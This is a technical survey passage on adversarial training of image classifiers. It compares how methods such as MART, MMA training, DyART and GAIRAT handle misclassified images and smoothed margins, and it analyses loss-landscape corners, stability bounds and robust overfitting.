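MMA training and DyART both leave misclassified images unperturbed. Wang, Zou and colleagues tested whether this is wise in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples* (2020). They first trained an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. It misclassified 13% of the unaltered training images. They grouped those images, selected an equal number of correctly classified ones as a second group, then retrained the same network several times, changing the treatment of one group at a time.

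- When they left the misclassified group unperturbed, robust accuracy on the test set fell drastically. Doing the same to the correct group had only a slight effect.
- When they perturbed the misclassified group with a weak one-step attack instead of PGD, robust accuracy barely changed. For the correct group, the weaker attack tended to reduce it.
- When they added a term that rewards stable predictions under attack, robust accuracy improved for both groups, and more for the misclassified one.

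So training benefits from perturbing these images, but the quality of the perturbation hardly matters. This raises doubts about MMA training and DyART, though the experiment doesn't reproduce their rule. Both methods start to defend an image as soon as the network classifies it correctly, whereas the first test left a fixed group of hard images unperturbed throughout training, even after the network had learned to classify some of them. The test may therefore show the harm from never defending the hardest 13% of images, rather than the harm from waiting until the network gets them right.

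Wang and colleagues built Misclassification Aware Adversarial Training (MART) on these results. They reason that asking for a correct prediction under attack may be too much when the network is wrong even without one. It can still learn to give the same answer for the original and the perturbed image. For an image x and its perturbed version x′, the MART loss is

$$\mathrm{BCE}(x') + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)\,\big(1-p_y(x)\big).$$

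Here p denotes the network's class probabilities. The first term is cross-entropy on the perturbed image plus $-\log(1 - \max_{k\ne y} p_k(x'))$, which penalises confidence in the most probable wrong class. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how much the probabilities change under attack. The last factor gives the divergence more weight when the true class has a low probability on the unaltered image.

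That factor replaces a hard split between correctly and incorrectly classified images. It is 0.1 for an image with a true-class probability of 0.9 and 0.8 for an image with a probability of 0.2. It doesn't jump when the prediction changes, so MART passes the boundary test that DyART's weights fail. The factor also depends on the network's parameters, so training can reduce the loss by raising the true class's probability as well as by making the prediction more stable.

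However, a low probability for the true class does not always mean a mistake. With ten classes, an image with a probability of 0.40 for the true class and about 0.07 for each rival is correctly classified and has a factor of 0.60. An image with 0.45 for the true class and 0.50 for one rival is misclassified but has a smaller factor, 0.55.

In *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training*, Liang, Qian and colleagues (2022) treat misclassified images in the opposite way to MART. They argue that studying the robustness of a misclassified image makes no sense, so they set its perturbation budget to zero and train on the unaltered image with MART's boosted cross-entropy.

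Each correctly classified image gets one of three budgets, depending on its estimated margin. For the 40% of images with the lowest margins, the budget is the largest margin in that group. For the next 30% it is the group's average margin, and for the top 30% it is the smallest margin in the group. All three budgets therefore lie between the 40th and 70th percentiles of the margins.

Their printed algorithm uses a separately trained network to decide which images are misclassified, but they also describe using the current network to redo the split every epoch. A fixed split would permanently exempt a group of hard images from attack, much like the condition in which Wang and colleagues saw robust accuracy collapse. The method also trains the network to match the logits of a mildly robust teacher, which may offset some of the drop in robust accuracy.

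### Ranking images without measuring distance

Other methods keep PGD training at a fixed budget and give more weight to vulnerable images. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) introduced GAIRAT, which counts the PGD steps needed to change an image's prediction. Call this number κ and the maximum number of steps K. One of its weight functions is

$$\omega = \tfrac12\Big[1+\tanh\big(c + 5(1-2\kappa/K)\big)\Big],$$

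where the constant c shifts the curve. GAIRAT multiplies the loss on each perturbed image by ω, after scaling the weights so that they add up to 1 across the batch. As c tends to infinity, the weights become equal and the method reduces to PGD training.

With K = 10 and c = 0, an image whose prediction flips after three steps has a weight of 0.98 before scaling. The weight is 0.50 after five steps, 0.02 after seven, and almost zero if the image is still classified correctly after all ten. GAIRAT is based on the argument that networks lack the capacity to fit every perturbed image, so they should use what they have on images near the boundary. The size of the loss does not identify those images well enough, because training on the highest-loss perturbations reduces large losses.

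A misclassified image needs no attack steps to fool the network, so GAIRAT normally gives it the maximum weight. Suppose a batch of 100 images contains 20 that are already misclassified, 30 that flip after five steps and 50 that never flip. The misclassified images then receive about 57% of the total weight, compared with 20% in ordinary PGD training. DyART does almost the opposite, giving these images no weight in the margin term. GAIRAT can also begin with a burn-in period of equal weights, because distances mean little before the network has learned much.

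*Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduces MAIL, which ranks images by probability margin, the network's probability for the true class minus its highest probability for any other class. The margin is negative for a misclassified image and passes smoothly through zero as the image crosses the decision boundary, so the ranking covers both correctly classified and misclassified images.

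Xu and colleagues argue that neither measure reliably indicates distance to the decision boundary. They cite the MAIL work as evidence that step counts are likely to be inaccurate measures of robustness. Their objection to logit margins, described in the first section, also applies to probabilities. In a two-class linear classifier, doubling the logits can raise a probability margin from 0.46 to 0.76 without moving the boundary.

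The settings that Xu and colleagues used for GAIRAT show how a step count can misrepresent an image's margin. Each of the ten steps changes a pixel value by 0.007, and the budget is 8/255, or about 0.031. An image can therefore reach the edge of the allowed region in five steps, and later steps can't move it any farther away. Yet an image that flips on the seventh step gets about one twenty-eighth the weight of one that flips on the fifth, even if their margins are the same. All images that haven't flipped after ten steps look equally safe, whether their margins are 9/255 or 40/255. They can include a vulnerable image if the loss is too flat for PGD to make progress.

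GAIRAT's supporting evidence is inconclusive because its CIFAR-10 illustration compares the step count with the network's output distribution, not with measured distances in the input space. But GAIRAT presents its weights as a heuristic and leaves the best choice open, and a rough ranking may be enough to decide which images to emphasise. PGD also provides the step count with almost no extra computation, whereas DyART's slower search still returns only approximate boundary points. Xu and colleagues report higher robust accuracy for DyART than for GAIRAT or MAIL, but these methods differ in much more than how they rank images. A direct test would compare each ranking with distances from a long FAB search on the same network.

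### When the label is the mistake

A network may also appear to misclassify an image because the label is wrong and the network's prediction is right. GAIRAT gives such an image the highest weight. DyART and MMA training at first apply only cross-entropy to it. If the network eventually learns the false label, their margin term enlarges the region of the wrong class around the image, which can push the decision boundary closer to correctly labelled images nearby.

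*FrameShield* (2025), on detecting anomalies in video, argues that label noise can be more harmful in adversarial training than in ordinary training. Each video has a single label, and training selects the frames that look most anomalous. If a video labelled normal contains an anomalous frame, the perturbation tends to exaggerate its anomalous traits. Training then keeps selecting the same frame, with the wrong label, and may fail to converge. The selection step makes the problem worse than in image classification, where every image has its own label.

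*Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* (2025) proposes a loss that gradually identifies mislabelled examples so that the network stops learning from them. Its adversarial element changes the weights of training examples rather than their pixels, so it offers no direct evidence about robustness to perturbed images. A margin method could similarly reduce the weight of images that stay far on the wrong side of the boundary. GAIRAT's general formulation allows training to discard such outliers, but its published version doesn't account for them and gives every misclassified image a large weight.

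## Why smooth the maximum over classes, and what does it cost?

The logit margin depends on the highest logit among the incorrect classes, and this maximum is not differentiable where two of those logits tie for highest. MMA training and DyART both replace it with a smoothed maximum, so they measure distance to a boundary that is slightly closer to the image than the network's real one.

### A gradient that jumps

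Take a classifier with two input features and three classes, where A is the correct class and the logits are

$$z_A = 2, \qquad z_B = x_1, \qquad z_C = x_2.$$

At the point (1.01, 1.00), the runner-up is B, the logit margin is $2 - x_1 = 0.99$, and its gradient is (−1, 0). At (1.00, 1.01), the runner-up is C and the logit margin is still 0.99, but its gradient is (0, −1). Moving the input by only 0.014 has turned the gradient by 90 degrees.

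Ding and colleagues found that the gradients of the logit margin were unstable in practice, which they attribute to these jumps. They also object that the maximum ignores most of the logits. When B's logit is 1.01 and C's is 1.00, the gradient does not reflect how close C is to B. Lowering B's logit by 0.5 would raise the logit margin by only 0.01, because C would become the runner-up.

### The log-sum-exp replacement

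The usual smooth substitute for the maximum is the log-sum-exp function with a temperature β:

$$S_\beta = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_{k\ne y} e^{\beta z_k}.$$

To see how close it is to the true maximum, write M for the highest rival logit and take $e^{\beta M}$ out of the sum:

$$S_\beta = M + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_{k\ne y} e^{\beta(z_k - M)}.$$

With K classes, the sum has K − 1 terms. None exceeds 1, and the runner-up's term equals 1, so the sum lies between 1 and K − 1. Therefore

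$$M \;\le\; S_\beta \;\le\; M + \frac{\log(K-1)}{\beta}.$$

MMA training uses β = 1 and DyART uses β = 5. The table gives the largest possible gap between the smoothed and true maximum, in logits.

| Number of classes | β = 1 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (CIFAR-10) | 2.20 | 0.44 |
| 200 (Tiny-ImageNet) | 5.29 | 1.06 |

The gap reaches these values only when all rival classes have equal logits. If two rivals tie for the largest logit and the rest are far lower, the gap is 0.69 at β = 1 and 0.14 at β = 5, whatever the number of classes. If one rival on CIFAR-10 has the largest logit and the other eight are each lower by 3, the gap is 0.34 at β = 1 and less than a millionth at β = 5.

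The gradient of $S_\beta$ is a weighted average of the rivals' gradients, with weights proportional to $e^{\beta z_k}$. In the example with β = 5, B and C have weights of 0.51 and 0.49 at the first point and the reverse at the second, so the gradient now turns by less than 3 degrees.

The closest boundary point can still jump after smoothing. With β = 5, two points on the smoothed boundary, near (2.00, 1.01) and (1.01, 2.00), are equally close to (1, 1) in the ℓ2 norm, so a small movement of the input can make either one the closest. With β = 1, the boundary is much rounder and has a single closest point at (1.31, 1.31).

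### A lower bound on the margin

Replacing the maximum with $S_\beta$ gives the soft logit margin, $\Phi_\beta = z_y - S_\beta$. The soft boundary is the set of points where $\Phi_\beta = 0$, and the soft margin is the distance from an image to the nearest such point.

The soft margin never exceeds the margin. At the point on the real boundary closest to an image, the logit margin is zero, so $\Phi_\beta$, which never exceeds the logit margin, is zero or negative. If $\Phi_\beta$ is positive at the image, then by continuity it reaches zero somewhere on the line segment between the two points, no farther from the image than the real boundary. With three or more classes, the network still classifies every point on the soft boundary correctly, with a logit margin of at most $\log(K-1)/\beta$.

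At (1, 1) in the example, the ℓ∞ margin is 1. Raising both coordinates by $1 - \log 2/\beta$ reaches the soft boundary, so the soft margin is 0.31 at β = 1 and 0.86 at β = 5.

The soft margin is a lower bound on the exact margin, so if training raises an image's soft margin above 8/255, its exact margin must be above 8/255 too. But a lower bound can rise while the quantity it bounds stays the same or falls, so increasing the soft margins doesn't necessarily increase the exact ones, contrary to what Xu and colleagues write.

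Multiplying all the logits by 5 leaves the real boundary where it is, but moves the soft boundary as much as raising β from 1 to 5 would. In the example, the soft margin grows from 0.31 to 0.86 with no gain in robustness. If A's logit first drops from 2 to 1.95, the soft margin still rises to 0.81, even though the margin falls from 1 to 0.95. Setting the target as a distance was meant to stop training from making progress by inflating the logits, but smoothing makes this partly possible again. An image can gain at most the difference between its margin and its soft margin this way, and that difference shrinks as β grows.

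*Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues, 2023) applies the same smoothing at a different stage. It first divides each logit difference by a bound on how fast that difference can change, giving a guaranteed distance for each rival class, then smooths the minimum over those distances. Inflating the logits raises the differences and the bounds together, so the shortcut no longer works. The gap is still $\log(K-1)$ divided by the temperature, but it is now a distance. Keeping it below 0.01 for ten classes requires a temperature of about 220.

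DyART's search may miss the closest point on the soft boundary, so it does not give a provable lower bound.

### Correct images on the wrong side

Because the soft boundary lies closer, some correctly classified images fall on the wrong side of it. In terms of the network's probabilities, an image is on the right side when

$$p_y > \Big(\sum_{k\ne y} p_k^{\,\beta}\Big)^{1/\beta}.$$

With β = 1, the right-hand side is the total probability of the other classes, so the true class needs a probability above one half. As β grows, the right-hand side approaches the highest probability among the other classes, and the inequality approaches the ordinary condition for a correct prediction. Suppose a network gives the true class a probability of 0.36 and two other classes 0.32 each. The prediction is correct, but with β = 5 the right-hand side is 0.368, so the inequality fails.

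DyART defines no soft margin for such an image and applies only cross-entropy to it, with no margin penalty. These images have some of the smallest logit margins of all correctly classified images, and many are probably close to the real boundary too, so they are the kind of image the penalty is meant to favour. The sudden loss of weight described in the previous section therefore happens slightly before the network makes a mistake.

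Xu and colleagues don't report how many images this affects. On CIFAR-10 the number may be small, since an image with one clear runner-up is at risk only if its logit margin is almost zero. It could be larger on Tiny-ImageNet, where many similar classes can have similar logits and the gap can reach 1.06.

MMA training uses β = 1, so its band of such images is wider. The effect on them is milder, though, because its two loss terms have already merged into ordinary cross-entropy at the soft boundary.

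### Why cross-entropy works at the boundary

MMA training locates a point on the soft boundary and then minimises cross-entropy there, although its theory is about the logit margin. With β = 1, the two are closely linked:

$$\mathrm{CE} = \log\frac{e^{z_y} + \sum_{k\ne y} e^{z_k}}{e^{z_y}} = \log\big(1 + e^{-\Phi_1}\big).$$

Cross-entropy thus depends on the logits only through the soft logit margin, and it falls whenever that margin rises. Differentiating gives

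$$\nabla\,\mathrm{CE} = -(1 - p_y)\,\nabla \Phi_1,$$

for gradients with respect to either the weights or the input. Ding and colleagues call $-\Phi_1$ the soft logit margin loss. Its gradient points in the same direction as that of cross-entropy, and only the length differs.

The length also causes no problem at the boundary point, where $\Phi_1$ is zero and the true class has probability one half. The factor $1 - p_y$ is then one half for every image, so switching to cross-entropy halves every image's contribution without changing their relative weights, as long as the search has located the soft boundary accurately.

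The same link applies to attacks. PGD uses only the direction of the gradient, so both losses should produce the same perturbation. The exception is when the network is very confident, because the factor $1 - p_y$ then makes the cross-entropy gradient vanish. MMA training runs its PGD search on the soft logit margin loss, whose gradient doesn't contain this factor.

For other temperatures, the matching loss is the cross-entropy computed after multiplying the logits by β, which equals $\log(1 + e^{-\beta\Phi_\beta})$. DyART does not need this loss because it follows the gradient of the soft margin directly.

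### One back-propagation per search step

Smoothing also makes DyART faster. The original FAB attack needs one gradient per class at each step, but the smoothed maximum merges the rival logits into one number, so a single back-propagation returns the weighted average of their gradients. A 20-step search then takes 20 back-propagations. Without smoothing, it would take 200 for ten classes and 4,000 for Tiny-ImageNet.

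On CIFAR-10, each DyART search step takes about 43 ms. If back-propagation accounts for two-thirds of that, running ten back-propagations per step instead of one would lengthen a 20-step search from about 0.9 seconds to 6 seconds per batch.

Like smoothing, the exact maximum requires only one back-propagation, because its gradient involves a single rival class. Brooks and colleagues built a version of FAB that considers only the rival with the highest logit. This version may miss the nearest boundary, which can belong to a different class.

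Consider a second example, with an image at (0, 0) and the logits

$$z_A = 2, \qquad z_B = 1 + 0.5x_1 - 0.1x_2, \qquad z_C = 4x_2.$$

The runner-up is B, whose boundary is at an ℓ∞ distance of 1/0.6, or 1.67. C has a lower logit, but it rises so steeply that C's boundary is only 0.5 away. The original FAB compares the two distances and moves toward C. A search restricted to the runner-up moves toward B and returns a margin more than three times the true one.

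With β = 5, the first step of a smoothed search also moves away from C, because C's weight is only 0.7%, too little to outweigh B's push toward a lower $x_2$. With β = 1, C's weight is 27%, and the first step raises both coordinates by about 0.50, enough to reach C's boundary.

This weakens the argument, made by Ding, Xu and Fazlyab, each with their colleagues, that smoothing helps because it uses information from every logit. Formally, it uses every logit at any β, but a class whose logit is 1 below the runner-up's gets 37% of the runner-up's weight at β = 1 and less than 1% at β = 5. DyART's setting closely approximates the true maximum and, for the same reason, behaves much like a search against the runner-up alone unless other rivals have logits close to the runner-up's.

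Brooks and colleagues tested the soft boundary separately by putting each version of FAB into the hinge loss of Elsayed and colleagues. They attacked the networks at 8/255 with APGD-CE, AutoAttack's self-tuning PGD attack with cross-entropy. In the networks they selected for robustness, accuracy under this attack was 5.40% with the runner-up version and 25.70% with the soft boundary. Accuracy on unaltered images was about 85% in both cases.

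Both networks scored 0% under the full AutoAttack, so the soft boundary had only made adversarial examples harder for one attack to find. The first result also depends on how the networks were selected. Among those selected for ordinary accuracy, the soft boundary did worse, at 2.80% versus 4.46%. The trial is weak evidence about smoothing within DyART, because DyART also follows the exact gradient of the soft margin.

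### Choosing β

The published work offers little guidance on choosing β. Ding and colleagues' formula has no temperature, which fixes β at 1. Xu and colleagues use 5 in all their experiments, on both datasets, and describe it as relatively large. Their ablations vary α, the target and λ, but not β. Brooks and colleagues adopted 5 without trying other values.

A low β gives a rounder boundary and lets more classes influence the search, but it underestimates margins and excludes more correct images from DyART's penalty. A high β has the opposite effects and eventually brings back the jump. The weights of two leading rivals shift from 90:10 to 10:90 when the difference between their logits changes by 0.88 at β = 5, or by 0.09 at β = 50.

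The right β also depends on the network and the dataset. Doubling the logits has the same effect on the soft boundary as doubling β, so a fixed β becomes effectively larger if the logits grow during training. More classes widen the gap, so DyART would need a β of about 12 to keep the largest gap at 0.44 with 200 classes.

According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of networks with a guaranteed limit on their slope, Prach and Lampert added a temperature to a smooth loss of this kind, which let them certify more images at large radii. EMMA, a later loss for these networks, focuses on the current runner-up instead of requiring the same large radius against every class.

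In DyART, β determines where the soft boundary lies, which sets the distance the search measures and which images have a soft margin at all. The constant α in the exponential penalty determines how much weight an image at that distance gets. The two are easy to confuse, especially because Brooks and colleagues describe α as smoothing the exponential, but they have different units because β multiplies logits and α multiplies distances.

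## Does a smoother loss make adversarial training work better?

Log-sum-exp removes corners from the loss as a function of the logits, but people who call a loss smooth may have a different surface in mind. The word has three common uses in work on adversarial training:

- Smooth in the logits: the slope of the loss changes continuously as the logits change. Cross-entropy has this property and the hinge does not.
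- Smooth around an input: the weights stay fixed while the image changes. An attack climbs this surface.
- Smooth in the weights: the images stay fixed while the network changes. The optimiser descends this surface.

Many papers also use "smooth" to mean flat, which is different from having no corners. For example, $1000w^2$ has no corners but rises steeply away from zero, while $0.001|w|$ has a corner but is almost flat.

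There is little evidence that making the loss smooth in the logits raises robustness by itself. In the trial by Brooks and colleagues, final accuracy under AutoAttack was 0% with or without smoothness. A smooth loss also leaves corners in the adversarial training objective as a function of the weights, because that objective contains a maximum over perturbations.

### A corner that grows with the budget

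Take a classifier with one weight $w$, an input $x$ with label +1, and a logit margin of $wx$. An attacker who can move $x$ by up to ε lowers the logit margin by $\varepsilon|w|$. With logistic loss, the worst-case loss is

$$\log\big(1 + e^{-(wx - \varepsilon|w|)}\big).$$

The logistic function is smooth, but $|w|$ has a corner at zero. The slope of the worst-case loss there is $-(x+\varepsilon)/2$ from the left and $-(x-\varepsilon)/2$ from the right, so it jumps by $\varepsilon$. The jump occurs because the attacker lowers the input to $x-\varepsilon$ when $w$ is positive and raises it to $x+\varepsilon$ when $w$ is negative.

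A different smooth loss would not remove the corner. If the loss has slope $\ell'(0)$ at a logit margin of zero, the jump is $2\varepsilon|\ell'(0)|$, so the choice of loss only changes the size of the jump.

In *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (2020), Liu, Salzmann and colleagues plot the mirror image of this function for $x = 1$ at two budgets. At ε = 0.6, the slope is −0.8 just below $w = 0$ and −0.2 just above it, so gradient descent passes through zero and keeps increasing $w$. At ε = 1.2, the slopes are −1.1 and +0.1, so the loss is lowest at $w = 0$, where the classifier ignores its input. For linear classifiers with three or more classes, Liu and colleagues prove that zero weights minimise the adversarial loss whenever the budget is large enough.

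Gradient descent with a fixed step size doesn't settle at such a minimum. With ε = 1.2 and a step size of 0.1, a weight of 0.105 falls by about 0.01 per step and crosses zero on the eleventh step. The next step returns it to about 0.105, and the cycle repeats. Near a smooth minimum, the steps would shrink along with the gradient.

### What the corner does to optimisation

For a general network, Liu and colleagues assume that the ordinary loss is smooth in the weights. Its gradient with respect to the weights changes by at most $H$ per unit change in the weights and by at most $C$ per unit change in the input. The gradient of the adversarial loss $L_\varepsilon$ then satisfies

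$$\|\nabla L_\varepsilon(\theta_1) - \nabla L_\varepsilon(\theta_2)\| \le H\|\theta_1-\theta_2\| + 2\varepsilon C.$$

The last term appears because two perturbed versions of the same image can be up to 2ε apart. It doesn't shrink as the two sets of weights approach each other, so the gradient can jump. In the one-weight model, $C$ is one half near $w = 0$, so the bound allows a jump of ε, which is exactly how much the gradient jumps at the corner.

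Margin losses can have jumps of the same kind, in addition to the corners of their penalties at the target. When two boundary points are equally close to an image, a tiny change in the weights can switch the MMA update from one to the other. Both points are at distance $R$ from the image, where $R$ is the image's margin, so they are at most $2R$ apart and $R$ replaces ε in the bound. The jumps should therefore be small for vulnerable images, and for nearly all images early in training, when most margins are close to zero.

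Liu and colleagues also bound how often large gradients can occur late in training. For stochastic gradient descent with a suitable step size, the probability that the gradient's norm exceeds $k\varepsilon C$ is less than $4/(k^2-2k+4)$ for any $k$ of at least 2. The bound is one third at $k = 4$, but it is 1 at $k = 2$ and so gives no information there. Because it is an upper bound, it also can't prove that large gradients do occur.

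In experiments with ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, a larger perturbation budget made gradients smaller at the start of training, when the network was stuck near its initial weights, and larger at the end, when it should have been converging. It also increased the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian, which measure how sharply the loss curves around the final weights.

Liu and colleagues then checked whether this curvature comes with changes in the worst perturbation. They moved the trained weights a small distance in opposite directions and compared the perturbations that PGD found for the two resulting networks. The perturbations were nearly the same when the weights moved along a random direction but differed greatly along the direction of sharpest curvature, as we would expect from the one-weight model.

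Their remedy is to start with a small budget and increase it during training, as Ding and colleagues also did. The final objective still has corners, but training avoids the worst of them while the network is near its initial weights. On MNIST, at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, a growing budget worked over a wider range of learning rates than a constant one. Gradually increasing the learning rate instead of the budget did not bring similar benefits.

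The effect on robustness at ordinary budgets is smaller. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, increasing the budget linearly raised robust accuracy under APGD-CE from 42.74% to 44.31% and left ordinary accuracy almost unchanged. For a VGG network, an older design, the same change raised ordinary accuracy by 4.7 percentage points but robust accuracy by only 0.4. When Ding and colleagues trained with a final budget of 8/255, increasing the budget gradually slightly lowered robust accuracy at 8/255, from 46.47% to 46.19%. A growing budget mainly helps when training would otherwise fail, and its direct benefit to robustness is small and inconsistent.

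### Why corners might cause overfitting

Adversarial training often leads to robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images after a certain epoch but falls on the test images. One possible explanation, based on the theory of algorithmic stability, is that the loss function has corners.

A training method is stable if replacing one training example barely changes the final network. A network trained this way should perform about as well on new data as on its training data. Stability is measured by how much the final weights would differ if the same network were trained twice, on two datasets that differ in one of their $n$ examples.

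Most steps use an example that both datasets contain. If the loss is convex and smooth in the weights, and the steps are short enough, such a step never moves the two networks farther apart. Only a step on the example that differs can do that, and that example comes up on average once every $n$ steps.

Training two networks on the same example can also move them apart near a corner in the loss. In the one-weight model with $x = 1$ and ε = 1.2, one gradient step of size 0.1 moves weights of −0.001 and 0.001 to about 0.109 and −0.009, so the distance between them grows from 0.002 to 0.118.

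*On the Algorithmic Stability of Adversarial Training* (Xing, Song and Cheng, 2021) and *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) derive bounds from this. In the table, τ is the step size, $T$ the number of steps, $G$ the maximum gradient length and $J = 2\varepsilon C$ the largest jump. All three bounds assume a loss that is convex in the weights and omit constant factors.

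| Analysis | Assumed shape of the training objective | Distance between the final weights |
|---|---|---|
| Hardt and colleagues (2016), ordinary training | Smooth | $G\tau T/n$ |
| Xing and colleagues | Corners of any size | $G\tau\sqrt T + G\tau T/n$ |
| Xiao and colleagues | Gradient jumps of at most $J$ | $J\tau T + G\tau T/n$ |

If training makes 200 passes through 50,000 images, one image at a time, the extra term in the bound by Xing and colleagues is about 16 times as large as the ordinary one. They also construct a smooth, convex loss for which adversarial training becomes unstable at this rate, so a better proof could not remove the term in general. Extremely small steps would restore stability, but Xing and colleagues consider them impractical. Training on 50,000 images would take 2.5 billion steps by their formula.

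Xiao and colleagues object that this bound is the same for every budget. When ε is almost zero, adversarial training is nearly the same as ordinary training and should overfit just as little. Their own extra term is proportional to ε, but it grows with $T$ instead of $\sqrt T$, so it is the smaller of the two only when $J$ is less than $G/\sqrt T$. In the example with 200 passes, the largest jump would have to be less than about 1/3,000 of the greatest gradient length. For long training at ordinary budgets, the older bound may well be tighter.

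In their account of robust overfitting, continued training reduces the error on the training set, but the term $J\tau T$ keeps growing and eventually outweighs the improvement. The best time to stop is when the sum of the two is smallest. With plenty of data, this time is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so quadrupling the budget $\varepsilon$ would halve it. The same analysis also supports averaging the weights during training, which halves the bound on the generalisation gap (the difference between training and test performance).

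Xiao and colleagues tested the dependence on ε by training networks at a fixed learning rate with budgets from 2/255 to 10/255. Robust test accuracy declined faster at larger budgets, as the theory predicts. But a larger budget also makes the training images harder to fit, which could produce the same pattern even if corners had no effect.

The bound fits the timing of overfitting less well. Their main experiments use a learning rate of 0.1 for 100 epochs, 0.01 for the next 50 and 0.001 for the last 50, and overfitting begins at around epoch 100. With a changing learning rate, $\tau T$ becomes the sum of all the step sizes, and the last 100 epochs add only 5.5% to the sum from the first 100. The bound therefore almost stops growing just when overfitting begins. It may describe one source of instability, but it can't explain why overfitting starts when the learning rate drops.

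The extra term also stays the same regardless of the number of training examples, whereas Liu and colleagues cite evidence that more data narrows the gap in practice. *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2024) adds information about the data distribution to the bounds. In *Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training* (2025), Tian and Mao point out that these bounds still don't vanish as the dataset grows.

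*PRBench* (2025), a benchmark for probabilistic robustness, reuses the assumption of limited gradient jumps to derive a similar stability bound. Its lemma omits the step size from the jump term. The result still holds for step sizes below 1, but at a step size of 0.01 the term is a hundred times larger than necessary.

### Removing the corner

Xing and colleagues add a little random noise to the weights and the inputs before they compute each attack, so that training rarely lands exactly on a corner of the adversarial loss. Their theorems cover linear regression, logistic regression and a smoothed hinge. In all three, the ordinary loss is already smooth, and only the attack creates the corners.

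A linear regression experiment measured how much the gradient changed from one step to the next, relative to the change in the weights. Noise reduced the 99.9th percentile of this ratio from 323 to 234 in one setting and 248 in another, while the mean fell only from 179 to 168 and 175. This suggests that the noise mostly prevents rare, large jumps. A smaller generalisation gap was also reported for deep networks on CIFAR-10.

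The type of attack also affects how smooth the loss is. For a linear model, an ℓ2 attack creates a corner where all the weights are zero, but an ℓ∞ attack creates one wherever any single weight is zero. Xing and colleagues conclude that ℓ∞ training, the more common choice on CIFAR-10, is generally less stable.

*Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2024) smooths the objective with a Moreau envelope, which replaces the loss $h(w)$ with

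$$\min_u \Big[h(u) + \frac{1}{2\mu}\|u-w\|^2\Big].$$

For $h(w) = |w|$, this replaces the corner with the parabola $w^2/(2\mu)$ near zero. Smoothing a convex loss this way preserves its minimum and changes only the path that training takes toward it. The resulting algorithm is uniformly stable and, according to the paper, reduces robust overfitting in practice.

Tian and Mao blame the sign function in PGD. If a pixel's gradient is 0.001 in one network and −0.001 in a nearly identical one, PGD moves the pixel by a full step in opposite directions. They replace the sign of the gradient $g$ with $\tanh(cg)$, which passes smoothly through zero. With $c = 10$, each move is only 1% of a full step. Smaller values of $c$ narrowed the generalisation gap in their experiments, as their theory predicts.

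But the smoother attack was also weaker, even on the training images, and Tian and Mao warn that training with it may not protect a network against ordinary PGD. A method can narrow the gap by lowering robust accuracy on the training set without raising it on the test set. Their result supports the claim that the sign function affects overfitting, but not the claim that removing it makes networks more robust.

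The theory is also too loose to describe real training. For non-convex losses, the bound has a factor that is a sum of powers of a number no smaller than 2, divided by the number of training examples, $n$. The sum gains one term per training step, so with 50,000 examples it exceeds $n$ by the 16th step.

In the one-weight model, a weaker attack can help when the budget is too large. If $x = 1$, ε = 1.2, and the attacker moves the input by $-\varepsilon\tanh(10w)$ instead of $-\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, the training gradient becomes continuous and gradient descent settles at about $w = 0.12$. The true worst-case loss there is 0.705, slightly above the minimum of 0.693 at $w = 0$. But this classifier gets the input right with a margin of 1, whereas a classifier with zero weight gives the same output for every input. The weaker attack helps because the full budget exceeds any margin the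 model can achieve.

### Flat minima

If the loss stays low over a wide region around the final weights, small differences between the training and test data may do less harm. Liu and colleagues found that adversarial training tends to reach sharper minima as the perturbation budget grows, and *Adversarial Training Makes Weight Loss Landscape Sharper in Logistic Regression* (2021) argues the same for a simpler model.

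*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (Wu et al., 2020) presents a method for finding flatter minima. At each step, the method perturbs the images, then finds a small change to the weights that raises the loss further. It computes the gradient at the changed weights and applies the update to the original ones. Training thus favours weights for which the loss is also low at nearby weights. Tian and Mao cite this work as evidence that flatter minima usually generalise better.

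Flattening the objective does not remove its corners, because the method adds a maximum over weights to the one over images. In the one-weight model with $x = 1$ and ε = 1.2, a small adversarial change to the weight moves the corner but barely changes the size of the gradient jump there. Any benefit would have to come from the lower loss at nearby weights, so stability bounds based on gradient jumps don't explain it.

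Flatness is also hard to define for networks with ReLU units. Multiplying the weights going into a ReLU unit by 0.1 and those coming out by 10 doesn't change the function the network computes. But it makes the loss ten times as sensitive to a given change in the incoming weights, so the minimum looks sharper. Liu and colleagues mention this objection to the link between sharpness and generalisation. The objection weakens sharpness as an explanation, but a training method can improve robustness even if its measure of flatness depends on the scale of the weights.

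Both lines of theory support averaging the weights, because it tends to find wider minima and halves the stability bound. Xiao and colleagues note that recent work has combined it with early stopping to reduce robust overfitting, but that a large gap remains.

### Smooth activations

The strongest evidence for smoothness concerns the network's activation function. ReLU has a corner at zero, where its slope jumps from 0 to 1. SiLU, also known as Swish, is a smooth alternative:

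$$\mathrm{SiLU}(a) = \frac{a}{1+e^{-a}}.$$

Its slope is continuous and equals one half at zero. Using it makes the ordinary loss smoother in both the input and the weights, but the adversarial objective still has the corners that come from the attack. The one-weight model, for example, has a corner even though it has no ReLU units.

In *Smooth Adversarial Training* (2020), Xie, Tan and colleagues replaced ReLU with smooth approximations and trained networks on ImageNet. For ResNet-50, robustness rose from 33.0% to 42.3% and ordinary accuracy rose by 0.9 percentage points, with no extra computation. A much larger network, EfficientNet-L1, reached 82.2% ordinary accuracy and 58.6% robustness, which were 9.5 and 11.6 points higher than the previous best defence. The ResNet-50 result is the better test of the activation, because network size may account for part of EfficientNet-L1's improvement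 over the earlier defence.

Xie and colleagues attribute the improvement to harder adversarial examples during training and better gradients for the weight updates. Changing the activation affects both, so the overall gain does not show how much each contributes. A smooth network should also give attacks at test time better gradients, so the improvement is less likely to come from a weakened attack.

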